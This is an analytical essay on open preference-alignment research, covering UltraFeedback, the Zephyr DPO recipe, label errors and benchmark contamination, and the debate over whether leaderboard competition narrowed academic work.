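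Cui and colleagues tested whether these marks reflected human preferences by training a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and comparing its choices with four datasets of human judgements. On average, the model's choice matched the human one 66.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open reward model with results on all four. The team also had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, while any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time, and random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4's labels were therefore about as good as one student's, and there were far more of them than a group of students could have produced.

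DPO needs pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues reduced each set of four answers to two. They labelled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked at random instead of taking the worst answer to add variety and make the task harder. Their paper defines the score as the mean of GPT-4's marks, but users soon found that the released pairs used the overall mark. This binarized version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

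The reduction made the data easy to use but discarded much of it. Suppose four answers have scores of 9, 8.5, 6 and 2. The 9 becomes the chosen answer, and the rejected one may be the 8.5 or the 2. DPO treats both pairs as the same kind of evidence, although GPT-4's scores differ by only 0.5 in one and by 7 in the other.

### The Zephyr recipe

Tunstall and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B to hold a conversation, using UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first version made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in the dialogues, filtered out unhelpful ones and kept about 200,000.

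After one pass over these dialogues, they ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs for three passes, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and a peak learning rate one-fortieth of the SFT rate. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, for a total of 32 to 64 GPU-hours, which a university group could rent or borrow.

The finished model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and which Meta trained on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. The comparison drew attention because it suggested that free AI feedback could replace an expensive labelling operation. But Llama 2 Chat scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval (92.66% against 90.60%) and much higher on the knowledge test MMLU (69.83 against 61.44). Zephyr was also much worse than the leading commercial models at maths and coding. The base model explains some of Zephyr's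 MT-Bench result, since Mistral's own chat version of it had already scored 6.84.

Tunstall and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B in four simpler ways to see what each step contributed. Each step lasted one pass over the data. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% (1.63) |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% (1.23) |
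| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54% (1.44) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07% (1.22) |

Adding DPO to SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 but the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.42 points. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.7 points, so the AlpacaEval gain is indistinguishable from chance. The paper gives no error for MT-Bench, which averages only 160 scores. One pass of DPO may have helped, but the only evidence for this is MT-Bench, a small test.

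The finished model, trained with three passes of DPO, provides stronger evidence. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 5 points above that of SFT alone, or about three standard errors. Its MT-Bench score may be slightly inflated, because the team compared several combinations of SFT and DPO passes on MT-Bench and used the best one for the final model. The team was surprised that further passes of DPO still raised the model's scores, because after one pass it already ordered the training pairs almost perfectly, which usually means that a model has begun to memorise them.

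The other two rows help explain what DPO added. Without SFT, the model did not learn the conversation format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. Extra SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 7 points, well beyond the error, although Tunstall and colleagues describe it as making no difference. Imitating the top-rated answers was therefore no substitute for comparing them with worse ones. The test is imperfect because those answers came from 17 models of very different quality, and some of the top-rated ones may have been worse than what the model could already write.

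### How the recipe became a test bed

On 10 November 2023, Hugging Face released the code for the whole process. Each recipe in the Handbook is a file that lists every setting of one training run, and the instructions advise newcomers to start by replicating Zephyr. The scripts also support LoRA, for groups with fewer GPUs. Some friction remained, as the installation guide warns that results depend on the exact version of PyTorch, the underlying software library. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists, among the responses to Donoho's article, Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

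Hugging Face's *The Alignment Handbook* spread well beyond its authors. On the code-sharing site GitHub, more than 5,300 users have bookmarked it, and users have made over 450 copies for their own work. Its developers kept adding recipes until at least July 2025, including a comparison of DPO with two of its variants. But Tunstall alone made about half of the 103 recorded changes.

For researchers, the main value of the recipe was as a fixed setup in which they could change one part at a time.

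*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the discarded rating gaps matter. The group, from the Korean university KAIST and UC Berkeley, changed DPO's loss so that a narrow win in GPT-4's ratings would push the model less than a clear one. They trained Google's Gemma models on the same 200,000 dialogues and on UltraFeedback, then tested them on MT-Bench. They listed Zephyr's score of 7.34 for reference, so readers who knew Zephyr could quickly see how the new models compared.

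Other groups studied the data itself. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), from Sogang University, Korea University and the company Upstage, looked for the preference pairs most useful for training. They selected the third of UltraFeedback's prompts whose four answers were all good and similar in quality. With DPO on Llama 3 8B, this third gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 17.7%, compared with 18.2% for the full dataset and 13.5% for a random third. With SimPO, a DPO variant, it gave 25.2%, compared with 17.5% for the full dataset. The full dataset still scored higher on MT-Bench with DPO, so careful selection saves data but slightly lowers some scores. This finding is useful to groups that must pay for their own labels, and reaching it required a large dataset that was already labeled.

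These examples support the claim that shared data and leaderboards opened the field to universities. University groups ran controlled experiments on preference training without hiring labellers or building an RLHF system, and they could publish results that others knew how to interpret. The examples don't establish whether those groups chose good questions.

### Why rankings may hold up when scores do not

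*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score on a benchmark as the main way to justify a new algorithm in machine learning. Statisticians would expect researchers who keep adjusting their models to one public test set to eventually fit its quirks. Defenders of benchmarks therefore have to explain why years of this competition do not ruin the test.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2024), in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, called benchmarks the keystone that holds the machine learning community together. He later set out his reasons in an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He argues that benchmarks have worked because the ranking of models holds up even when their scores do not, though he accepts nearly all the critics' points, including that benchmarks narrow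 research, reward gaming and favour large companies. In image recognition, a model's accuracy changes a great deal from one dataset to another, but models that did better on ImageNet, the main benchmark of the 2010s, also tended to do better elsewhere. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of noisy web images, and found the same ranking when they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch.

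If this held for preference alignment, it would answer much of the criticism. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs to know which is better, even if the measured win rate is inaccurate. Hardt himself doubts that the old stability carries over to language models. One reason is that nobody knows what was in each model's original training data, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained on more questions like those in the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same relevant data before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), from his group, finds that rankings on different benchmarks then largely agree.

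The Zephyr test bed has a similar advantage. When two methods start from the same SFT model and use the same preference pairs, neither benefits from better preparation.

Hardt notes, however, that statistical corrections can do little about a judge's bias at the frontier. When the tested model is at least as good as the judge, the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. The ImageNet evidence also comes from tests with fixed correct labels and from model designs that often differed widely, while preference researchers often compare near-identical models using a judge's opinions. Hardt's argument gives these researchers reason to trust large, repeated differences in rank but little reason to trust small ones.

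### Faulty marks and a public repair

Several faults in UltraFeedback came to light quickly, as they should have if open data lets researchers check one another. In autumn 2023 Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted the pairs by rating and found hundreds of chosen answers that had an overall mark of 10, the highest possible, but highly negative written critiques. It soon narrowed the search to about 2,000 suspect examples, affecting at most 3% of the prompts. These errors did disproportionate damage because an answer wrongly marked 10 would nearly always become the chosen one.

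Argilla reported the error to UltraFeedback's makers and to the Zephyr team. The user dvilasuero wrote in an edit to a Hugging Face page that the Zephyr team responded quickly and ran an extra experiment to check the proposed repair. Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four separate marks, the rule the Zephyr paper had described, and this changed the chosen answer in about half of them. Since so few marks were suspect, most of these changes probably came from close calls, where GPT-4's two ways of marking ranked different good answers first.

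Argilla then ran the Zephyr recipe with the new pairs and changed nothing else. Its model, Notus, scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 7.34, and 91.42% on AlpacaEval, compared with 90.60%. Argilla announced that Notus surpassed Zephyr on AlpacaEval, but the lead is smaller than the standard error. Replacing half of the chosen answers barely changed either score. Perhaps the choice between two good answers matters little in training, or perhaps these benchmarks were too coarse to detect better data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Argilla, a small company, could run it on eight GPUs within weeks of the original release because the data and code were public.

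The TruthfulQA questions in the training data caused a different problem, because TruthfulQA was also one of the tests Tunstall and colleagues used to compare Zephyr with other models. Zephyr's score of 57.4, against 44.9 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, was therefore unreliable. GPT-4 could probably use TruthfulQA's reference answers when it rated honesty, in which case the labels also carried some information about the correct answers. Cui and colleagues had removed 48 prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval and two other test sets, but they had not checked the many other benchmarks in use and advised researchers to check those themselves.

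Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out the overlap. Argilla then warned readers that the TruthfulQA results for both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate, and promised to leave the overlapping prompts out of later releases. The institute and Argilla each published a cleaned version of the pairs. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of a later model to retrain on one of these versions. The older version stayed online under its familiar name, so new groups still need to know about the problem to avoid it.

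### Dependence on GPT-4

Deleting a few prompts could not fix the reliance on GPT-4. GPT-4 had rated the training answers, written some of them, and judged the finished models, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 had written the dialogues for SFT. Small groups had avoided paying for human labels by relying on the preferences of one company's model, which they could not inspect.

Cui and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might favour certain positions, lengths and styles, and Tunstall and colleagues called their use of GPT-4 as a judge the main limitation of their study. To check GPT-4's judgments, Cui and colleagues had people and a Claude 3 model compare answers from their own UltraFeedback-trained model with those of rival models. The average win rates were 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude and 64.3% according to people. The averages for GPT-4 and people are close because larger differences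 on individual sets of prompts cancelled out. GPT-4 gave the model a win rate of 57.1% on one set, where people gave it 68.1%, and 61.0% on another, where people gave it 46.3%. Each set had fewer than 100 comparisons, so some of this is chance, but the human check supports GPT-4 less firmly than the averages suggest.

Later researchers used other models to check the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independently trained reward model's preferences matched the labels on about 75% of UltraFeedback's pairs. Llama and Qwen models trained without the mismatched pairs scored higher on almost every benchmark, so at least some of the removed labels were probably wrong.

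*Helpful or Safe?* found similar agreement, 73.0% and 74.6%, when two general reward models rescored 500 pairs. A scorer trained to recognise safe answers agreed with the label on only 45.2%. According to the abstract, this suggests that the single label reflects one compromise between helpfulness and safety. That may be right, but with 500 pairs, 45.2% is only just distinguishable from chance. Cui and colleagues, like Zephyr's developers, had also left out safety-related conversations, so a safety scorer may have had little to measure on many pairs.

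UltraFeedback's prompts remain useful even to researchers who distrust GPT-4's ratings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the prompts, generates new preference pairs for them and uses the original dataset as a baseline. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) scores and ranks answers with an open reward model, though it also reuses UltraFeedback's rating instructions.

Other 2026 projects still train on the binarized pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which studies learning from unreliable labels, takes the Zephyr team's version as it stands and deliberately swaps the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs. *MAPES* (2026) removes pairs with missing marks, pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher overall mark, and very long examples. After a further selection, it trains on 21,828 pairs. By then the answers were three years old, and many came from models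 far weaker than the small base models that researchers now train on them, such as Qwen3-8B. Researchers probably keep using the dataset more because it allows easy comparison with earlier papers than because its answers are good.

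## The case that competition for scores narrowed the research

Researchers keep using UltraFeedback because it makes their results easy to compare with earlier papers, but critics of the competition for scores worry that if every paper reports the same few scores, researchers have a strong reason to work on whatever raises them. The worry is related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measurement becomes less reliable once people compete to raise it. Hardt, introducing his book on benchmarks for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, lists the law among the standard objections to benchmarks. In preference alignment, the critics are mainly concerned that research narrows, which could happen even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

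### From a cheap score to neglected problems

The argument is that because AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores are cheap and familiar, reviewers come to expect a paper on preference training to improve on them. Authors need publications to get jobs and grants, so they choose projects that can produce an improvement within a few months, such as changing DPO's loss function. Problems whose solutions would leave the win rate unchanged, or lower it, get less attention than they deserve. This can happen without anyone cheating or even believing that win rates matter, since a doctoral student who doubts AlpacaEval still has to get a paper past the reviewers.

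Each step of the argument needs its own evidence, and the easiest to support is that researchers adopted the scores. In a 2024 post in his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert described the lowest level of success for an evaluation as use in every academic paper, and gave AlpacaEval and MT-Bench as examples. Counting the papers that report these scores would show how widely they were used.

Critics mostly offer testimony that reviewers demanded higher scores. To show it, they would need the reviews themselves, or evidence that papers with a small gain were accepted more often than equally good papers without one. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, write that top benchmark results became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major machine learning conferences, but they give no count. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye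 of the User*, mention in passing that a reviewer may reject a model that falls short of the best published score. All four are informed observers, but both papers discuss AI research before the competition on preference datasets and chatbot leaderboards began.

Showing that the scores determined what authors worked on is harder still, because publication counts show where people worked but give little evidence of why. Interviews with researchers can help. Researchers may also have had other motives. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who studies language generation, called it a shame that academics go along with gamed leaderboards when they could insist on more meaningful evaluation. A commenter on his blog replied that new techniques and models arrive so fast that people rarely stop to think about evaluation. If haste is the main cause, changing what reviewers expect would not help much.

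Finally, critics must show that the competition drew effort away from other problems. A falling share of papers on those problems is weak evidence, because in a growing field their number can rise even as their share falls. If the people who wrote about DPO variants would otherwise have done no alignment research, their work did not reduce research on safety or other problems.

### Leaderboards as a game

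*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) gives a formal theory of why competitors put so much effort into a score. It models a benchmark as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The benchmark's designer moves first by choosing how to test the models. The developers then decide, all at the same time, how much effort to spend on training that helps only with this benchmark.

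Each model has a latent quality, which the developers know and the designer cannot see. Its score rises with quality and with effort, although each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. The payoff to developer $i$ is

$$U_i = R_{\mathrm{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rank}(i)}$ is the reward for the model's place in the ranking, $e_i$ is the developer's effort and $c$ is its cost. A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts from which no developer can gain by changing only their own. Chen and colleagues consider only pure strategies, in which each developer settles on one definite level of effort and does not randomise.

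A small example shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. Suppose that without special preparation, model A scores 70 and model B scores 69. First place is worth 10 and second place is worth nothing. Over the range that matters, each unit of effort adds one point to a model's score and reduces its developer's payoff by 1.

B's developer can spend 1.5 units of effort, reach 70.5 and make a net gain of 8.5. A's developer then spends 1, reaches 71 and takes first place back. Both keep raising their effort until A's developer has spent 9 and reached 79. B's developer would now need to spend more than 10 to overtake, which is more than first place is worth, so it does best to spend nothing. But with B back at 69, A's developer is wasting 9 units and would also prefer to spend nothing. B can then overtake again with little more than 1. Whatever efforts the two developers choose, at least one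 of them would prefer to change.

The general proof has a similar logic. At an equilibrium, a weaker model can't rank above a stronger one. If holding the higher place is worth the effort to the weaker model's developer, taking it is worth the effort to the stronger model's developer, who needs no more extra training to get there. The weakest model therefore finishes last, and its developer has no reason to spend anything. The developer one place up can then stay ahead for free, and so on to the top of the table. The only possible equilibrium is the one in which nobody spends anything, and it exists only if every neighbouring pair of models satisfies

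$$c(e_r^{\mathrm{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Here $e_r^{\mathrm{req}}$ is the effort that the model in place $r$ needs to overtake the one above it, and the right-hand side is the extra reward for doing so. If the reward outweighs the effort for even one pair of adjacent models, the game has no equilibrium.

The paper's abstract states without qualification that current benchmarks lead to games with no equilibrium, but the theorem depends on this condition. The condition probably fails often, because models get similar scores both on tests that have become too easy and on new tests that are still too hard for all of them. Chen and colleagues worry that the order of models on a leaderboard may never settle, which would give developers a permanent reason to tune for the test. They do not conclude that leaderboards settle on the wrong order.

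### Tuning every model before the test

The designer can change this by training every model on the same data before the test. Hardt's group had already proposed this remedy for inconsistent rankings, and Chen and colleagues call it tune-before-test. In the example, suppose this training lifts A to 80 and B to 79, where progress is so slow that another point takes 12 units of effort. B's developer would need more than 12 units of effort to win a reward of 10, and A's developer is already first, so neither acts. This is now the only equilibrium, and it ranks the models by latent quality.

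To check their assumptions, Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tests including Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a proxy for quality. Without tuning, one model could overtake a larger neighbour on Winogrande after only 18 further training steps of eight examples each. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, even the easiest overtaking would take 384,668 more. That figure extrapolates fitted curves to more than 100 times the length of the plotted training, so it is best read as a sign that very many steps would be needed. Much less tuning may be enough to deter overtaking. For the pair they considered hardest to stabilise, they estimate that about 4 units of tuning would do so even if the higher place were worth 1,000 units of effort.

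The way a leaderboard combines its tasks also affects how hard it is to climb. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to reach first place, assuming that training on a task puts the model top on it. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged the scores, and 22 when it averaged the share of rivals each model beat. AlpacaEval is more exposed to a different kind of tuning, since one judge decides all 805 comparisons. Training a model to produce something that judge favors, such as longer answers, can improve its results on many prompts at once.

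### How academic authors differ from companies

Chen and colleagues considered model developers in general, but their assumptions fit companies better than university groups. A company may lose customers when it loses first place. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks model builders choose to highlight serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. Academics mostly compete for publication, and one author's success need not push another down. Dozens of papers can each report beating DPO in their own tables. Publication works more like a pass mark than a ranking, although a small gain that takes little effort is still very valuable to authors just below the mark.

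Unlike a rival in the game, a published baseline also can't respond to a new method, and the new method's author usually decides how carefully to tune the baseline. In the game, developers know how good their rivals are, and scores are exact or averaged over any noise. On AlpacaEval, random error often makes it hard to tell whether a new method has overtaken the old one, and reporting the best of several runs may take less effort than improving the method.

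Tune-before-test is also awkward for this field, because preference researchers want to compare the training itself. If an evaluator gave a DPO model and a model trained with a DPO variant the same additional preference training, much of the difference between them might disappear. The Zephyr recipe comes closer to an equivalent, provided that authors tune each method equally hard.

The theory's largest gap, for the critics' purposes, is that developers can choose how hard to train for its single benchmark but cannot choose to work on something else. The theory therefore explains an endless race for a score but does not show that the race draws people away from other problems.

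Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, address that question more directly by letting developers divide their investment among several capabilities, such as maths and coding. Payoffs rise smoothly with the win rate instead of jumping when two models swap ranks, so an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish quickly enough. Developers can end up with similar models if they are equally good at turning investment into each capability, but may specialise if their strengths differ.

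Raman and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena data that developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their distinct strengths. Competition on a shared leaderboard had not made their models interchangeable, which counts against a simple version of the critics' case. University groups may have been more likely to produce similar models, however. Many started from the same base model and preference pairs, with similarly small budgets, and Raman and colleagues' theory predicts the least variety when competitors are alike.

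### Benchmarks and monoculture

Koch and Peterson make the best-known historical case that competition for scores narrowed research. They interviewed 45 people from across AI research and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. They trace modern benchmarking to DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 1985, after AI had fallen short of its promises and lost its funding, DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had never processed, the most accurate would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods.

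In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one built on hand-written rules. A year later, when five more teams competed, the statistical approach won decisively. The contests settled a dispute that years of theoretical argument had not, and Koch and Peterson give benchmarking much of the credit for the field's later progress.

They also describe how the field largely gave up learning curves and alternatives to neural networks. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed the advantage of methods that needed little data. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these graphs. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin, partly because its makers could train a much larger network on graphics processors. Work on neural networks then grew rapidly,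 and work on rival approaches such as support vector machines declined.

Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning a research community organised around a few institutions, one line of research and a single value, accuracy. They argue that if only a top score earns a prestigious publication, a researcher's safest choice is to make small improvements to a method that already works. Critics make a similar argument about DPO and its variants.

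The evidence that benchmarks caused the narrowing is weaker than the evidence that the field narrowed. Publication on the rival methods stayed roughly level after 2013, which Koch and Peterson count as a decline because the whole field was growing. They also attribute much of the change to graphics processors, huge datasets and money from companies like Google, which arrived in the same period. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint that makes much the same argument, describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks favoured deep learning, which was so opaque that it was harder to judge by other means, so researchers came to depend on benchmarks even more.

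Deep learning was also extremely productive. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research. Their history covers decades of work across a whole discipline and ends in 2021, while the competition for preference scores occupied one subfield for about two years.

### What a ranking leaves out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used economics to describe what a ranking misses, treating the leaderboard and the people who use models as two kinds of buyer. In this analogy, the leaderboard values only a model's rank, while users also care about what the model costs to run, whether it handles unfamiliar inputs and whether it works equally well for everyone.

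They imagine a task on which a very simple model reaches 78% accuracy, a somewhat larger one 81%, and the best, a large neural network, 92%. Many users might want a small model with 85% accuracy, but its makers would gain little from the leaderboard, so few people would build one. In preference alignment, the makers of a method that matched DPO's win rate with half as many labels would also gain little from a leaderboard.

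Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that researchers built efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its language ability. Demand for cheaper models was enough of an incentive without a leaderboard. Researchers are more likely to neglect a problem when there is no such demand for a solution. Few people outside research, for instance, would pay to learn why DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer.

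Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, wants researchers to put this kind of question first. *Position* proposes that a paper should start with an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and test for it experimentally. One case it discusses is mixup, a method that trains a model on blends of two examples. If the idea behind mixup is right, the model's output should change fairly evenly as one example turns into the other, and a researcher can measure this directly. Similarly, a researcher with an explanation for DPO's falling probabilities could predict which pairs would show the largest drop and test the prediction on a small model, without measuring a win rate.

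Diaz-Rodriguez argues that chasing a single score hides the reasons for an improvement, and that reviewers tend to mistake scale and complexity for depth. This complicates the claim that leaderboards opened the field, because a small group that can easily compute a score may still lack the resources to take part if reviewers also expect large models and exhaustive comparisons. Diaz-Rodriguez advises reviewers not to reject work mainly because it lacks a record score. The paper supports its case with examples of successful research and does not measure how often reviewers reject good ideas.

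### Lambert on algorithms, data and targets

Lambert criticized the competition as a participant who had helped build TRL, a popular training library, at Hugging Face. He wrote in Interconnects that by 2024 TRL offered seven loss functions for DPO training alone, with more on the way. Yet the differences between algorithms were usually smaller than those between popular datasets.

He based this on experiments with Llama 2 13B. Training with DPO on an older, noisier Anthropic dataset raised scores on a collection of tests by 1.3 points, while training with DPO on UltraFeedback raised them by 2.9. Switching from DPO to PPO with the same data added 1.2 points. A much larger reward model and extra reasoning prompts gave no reliable improvement. These experiments compare DPO with PPO, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO's variants, which need their own controlled comparisons.

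If Lambert is right, many researchers were working where the gains were small. This only partly supports the critics, because better data raised scores too, so people who cared only about scores should have worked on data. New loss functions probably appealed to researchers because they cost little to test and come with a derivation for the theory section, whereas new data costs money and makes results harder to compare with earlier papers. The demand for novelty and the shortage of money may have shaped the research as much as the leaderboards did.

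Lambert also offered an innocent explanation, that progress in any new academic field tends to spread sideways for a while because many people are making their first contribution. Even so, he wanted open researchers to study fewer algorithms and datasets in more depth, and he expected work on data to distinguish the best academics. He also warned against trusting AlpacaEval blindly, noting that his team's PPO models had high length-controlled win rates but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

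His own benchmark had a similar problem. RewardBench tests reward models, and when he released it the leading ones mostly scored between 60% and 70%. About 100 models later, the best had passed 90% and he thought the test already needed replacing. He acknowledged that it was still unclear whether a high score meant a reward model would work well in RLHF.

By October 2026 Lambert's emphasis had moved to the choice of targets. "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," he wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026), where hill-climbing means raising a score step by step. He added that raising scores is expensive, but that developers understand how to do it much better than how to create a meaningful benchmark for the most advanced models. On this view, persuading academics to care less about win rates would have achieved little unless someone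 had also built good tests for the problems they were neglecting.

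## The case that leaderboards steered researchers less than critics say

Critics may be wrong to assume that researchers plan their work around scores. On the third interpretation of the contest, researchers already distrust rankings and use them only as rough guides, and when a measure fails, someone repairs or replaces it. Length control on AlpacaEval was one such repair, and tune-before-test would be another. If academics still wrote many similar papers about preference training, it may be because DPO needed little compute and small open models were easy to get. In that case, they would have written much the same papers without a leaderboard.

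### Eight researchers on how they choose models

The most direct evidence about trust comes from *The Trust Paradox* (2026), for which Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, all graduate students or postdocs, for 30 to 45 minutes each. Three worked in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Two worked on human-computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

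Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on other people's recommendations to choose a language model, and one NLP researcher put the share at 90%. Seven also relied heavily on trying models themselves. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One systems researcher had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab.

Sadeghi and colleagues call their central finding "pragmatic skepticism". They write that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids, for instance to shorten a list of candidates. Seven knew that companies can tune a model for a fixed test, and all eight preferred rankings built on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena's.

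This finding is less certain than it sounds. Participants who had barely heard of leaderboards can't have used them much, and in the paper's chart of responses, only six participants are listed as pragmatic skeptics and only three as using a leaderboard as a filter. Some opinions may also have formed during the interview. The team showed participants examples of both kinds of leaderboard, and the interviewer told anyone who didn't already know that small changes can reorder a ranking, then asked whether this changed their view. The safer conclusion is that most of these researchers chose their models without consulting a ranking.

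The interviews also contain evidence for the critics. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best available models, and one called this a tradition. Another participant described reviewers asking why a study had not used a larger model, although the researcher had no computer that could run one. Researchers in human-computer interaction reported no such pressure, and neither did those in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for formal guarantees. Most academic work on preference alignment appears at NLP and machine learning conferences, so of all the participants, the three NLP researchers most resemble the contest's competitors.

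Even their testimony is mixed. Comparing a method with the best model is a weaker requirement than beating it, and one of the three used leaderboards to find where the top models did badly, because new research could start there.

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed only eight people, too few to settle much. They recruited through one university's computer science department and through referrals, and some participants already knew the interviewer, who also coded all the interviews and regularly used leaderboards himself. Nobody checked the participants' accounts of their own habits. The biggest limitation for the dispute about research incentives is that most of the 19 standard questions concern choosing or ranking models, and none covers how participants chose their research topics. A doctoral student who picks a model on a friend's advice can still choose a thesis topic because reviewers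 reward a higher win rate.

### Distrust and compliance

Researchers distrusted benchmarks before chatbot leaderboards existed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey, mostly of academics, in which 88% of those who took a side agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmark performance. On average, respondents had guessed that 65% would agree. The sample probably contains too many Twitter users, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

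Supporters of the third view can cite the 88% as evidence that researchers are hard to fool. But distrust seems to do little to stop researchers from chasing scores, since the contest for win rates began a year later, when nearly everyone in the field already complained about such contests. One possible reason, suggested by the low guesses, is that authors who privately doubt a score may chase it anyway because they overestimate how seriously reviewers take it. The survey did not test this.

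Interviews also support the critics on the role of reviewers. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The interviewees thought benchmark improvements were the only results that reviewers accept without further justification. One mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "push numbers" and left that work to graduate students.

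For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. Product and policy staff generally wanted more evidence before acting on a better benchmark score, whereas academics tended to accept the improvement as progress in itself. The leader of one AI research team said an academic paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark.

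This evidence is all testimony from small samples, and nobody in these studies counted reviews. But three groups of interviewers, working in different years, heard much the same thing about language research. The critics' claim about reviewers therefore has better support than the brief remarks by Koch and Peterson and by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky provide. Researchers can evidently distrust rankings and still feel pressure to do well on them.

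### Tülu 3's unseen tests

The third view also holds that researchers repair the field's measures. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, was the most thorough attempt during the contest. The team trained Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used 12 development tests to choose data, methods and settings, and did not look at the scores on seven unseen tests while developing the models. The instructions and answer formats for the unseen tests came from a different design process, so that habits learned on one group of tests would not automatically help on the other.

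The unseen tests are mostly harder, so a lower score on them doesn't indicate a problem. The important question is whether an improvement on a development test also appears on its unseen counterpart. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the SFT version to the final version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Skill | Development test | Change | Unseen test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
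| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.3 | GPQA | +3.8 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | −1.9 | AGIEval | +3.1 |
| Maths | MATH | +12.2 | DeepMind Mathematics | +3.1 |
| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | BigCodeBench | −4.1 |
| Following exact instructions | IFEval | +9.6 | IFEval-OOD | +6.7 |
| Average | | +3.9 | | +2.5 |

On average, most of the improvement carried over to the unseen tests. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose more on those tests (3.4 points) than on the development tests (2.6 points). The training clearly did more than fit the development tests. The fall in coding is weak evidence of harm, because it amounts to about six of the 148 problems in this version of BigCodeBench.

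In maths, however, the larger model gained 9.3 points on MATH but only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and the models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it disrupted their reasoning and interfered with the program that extracts the answers.

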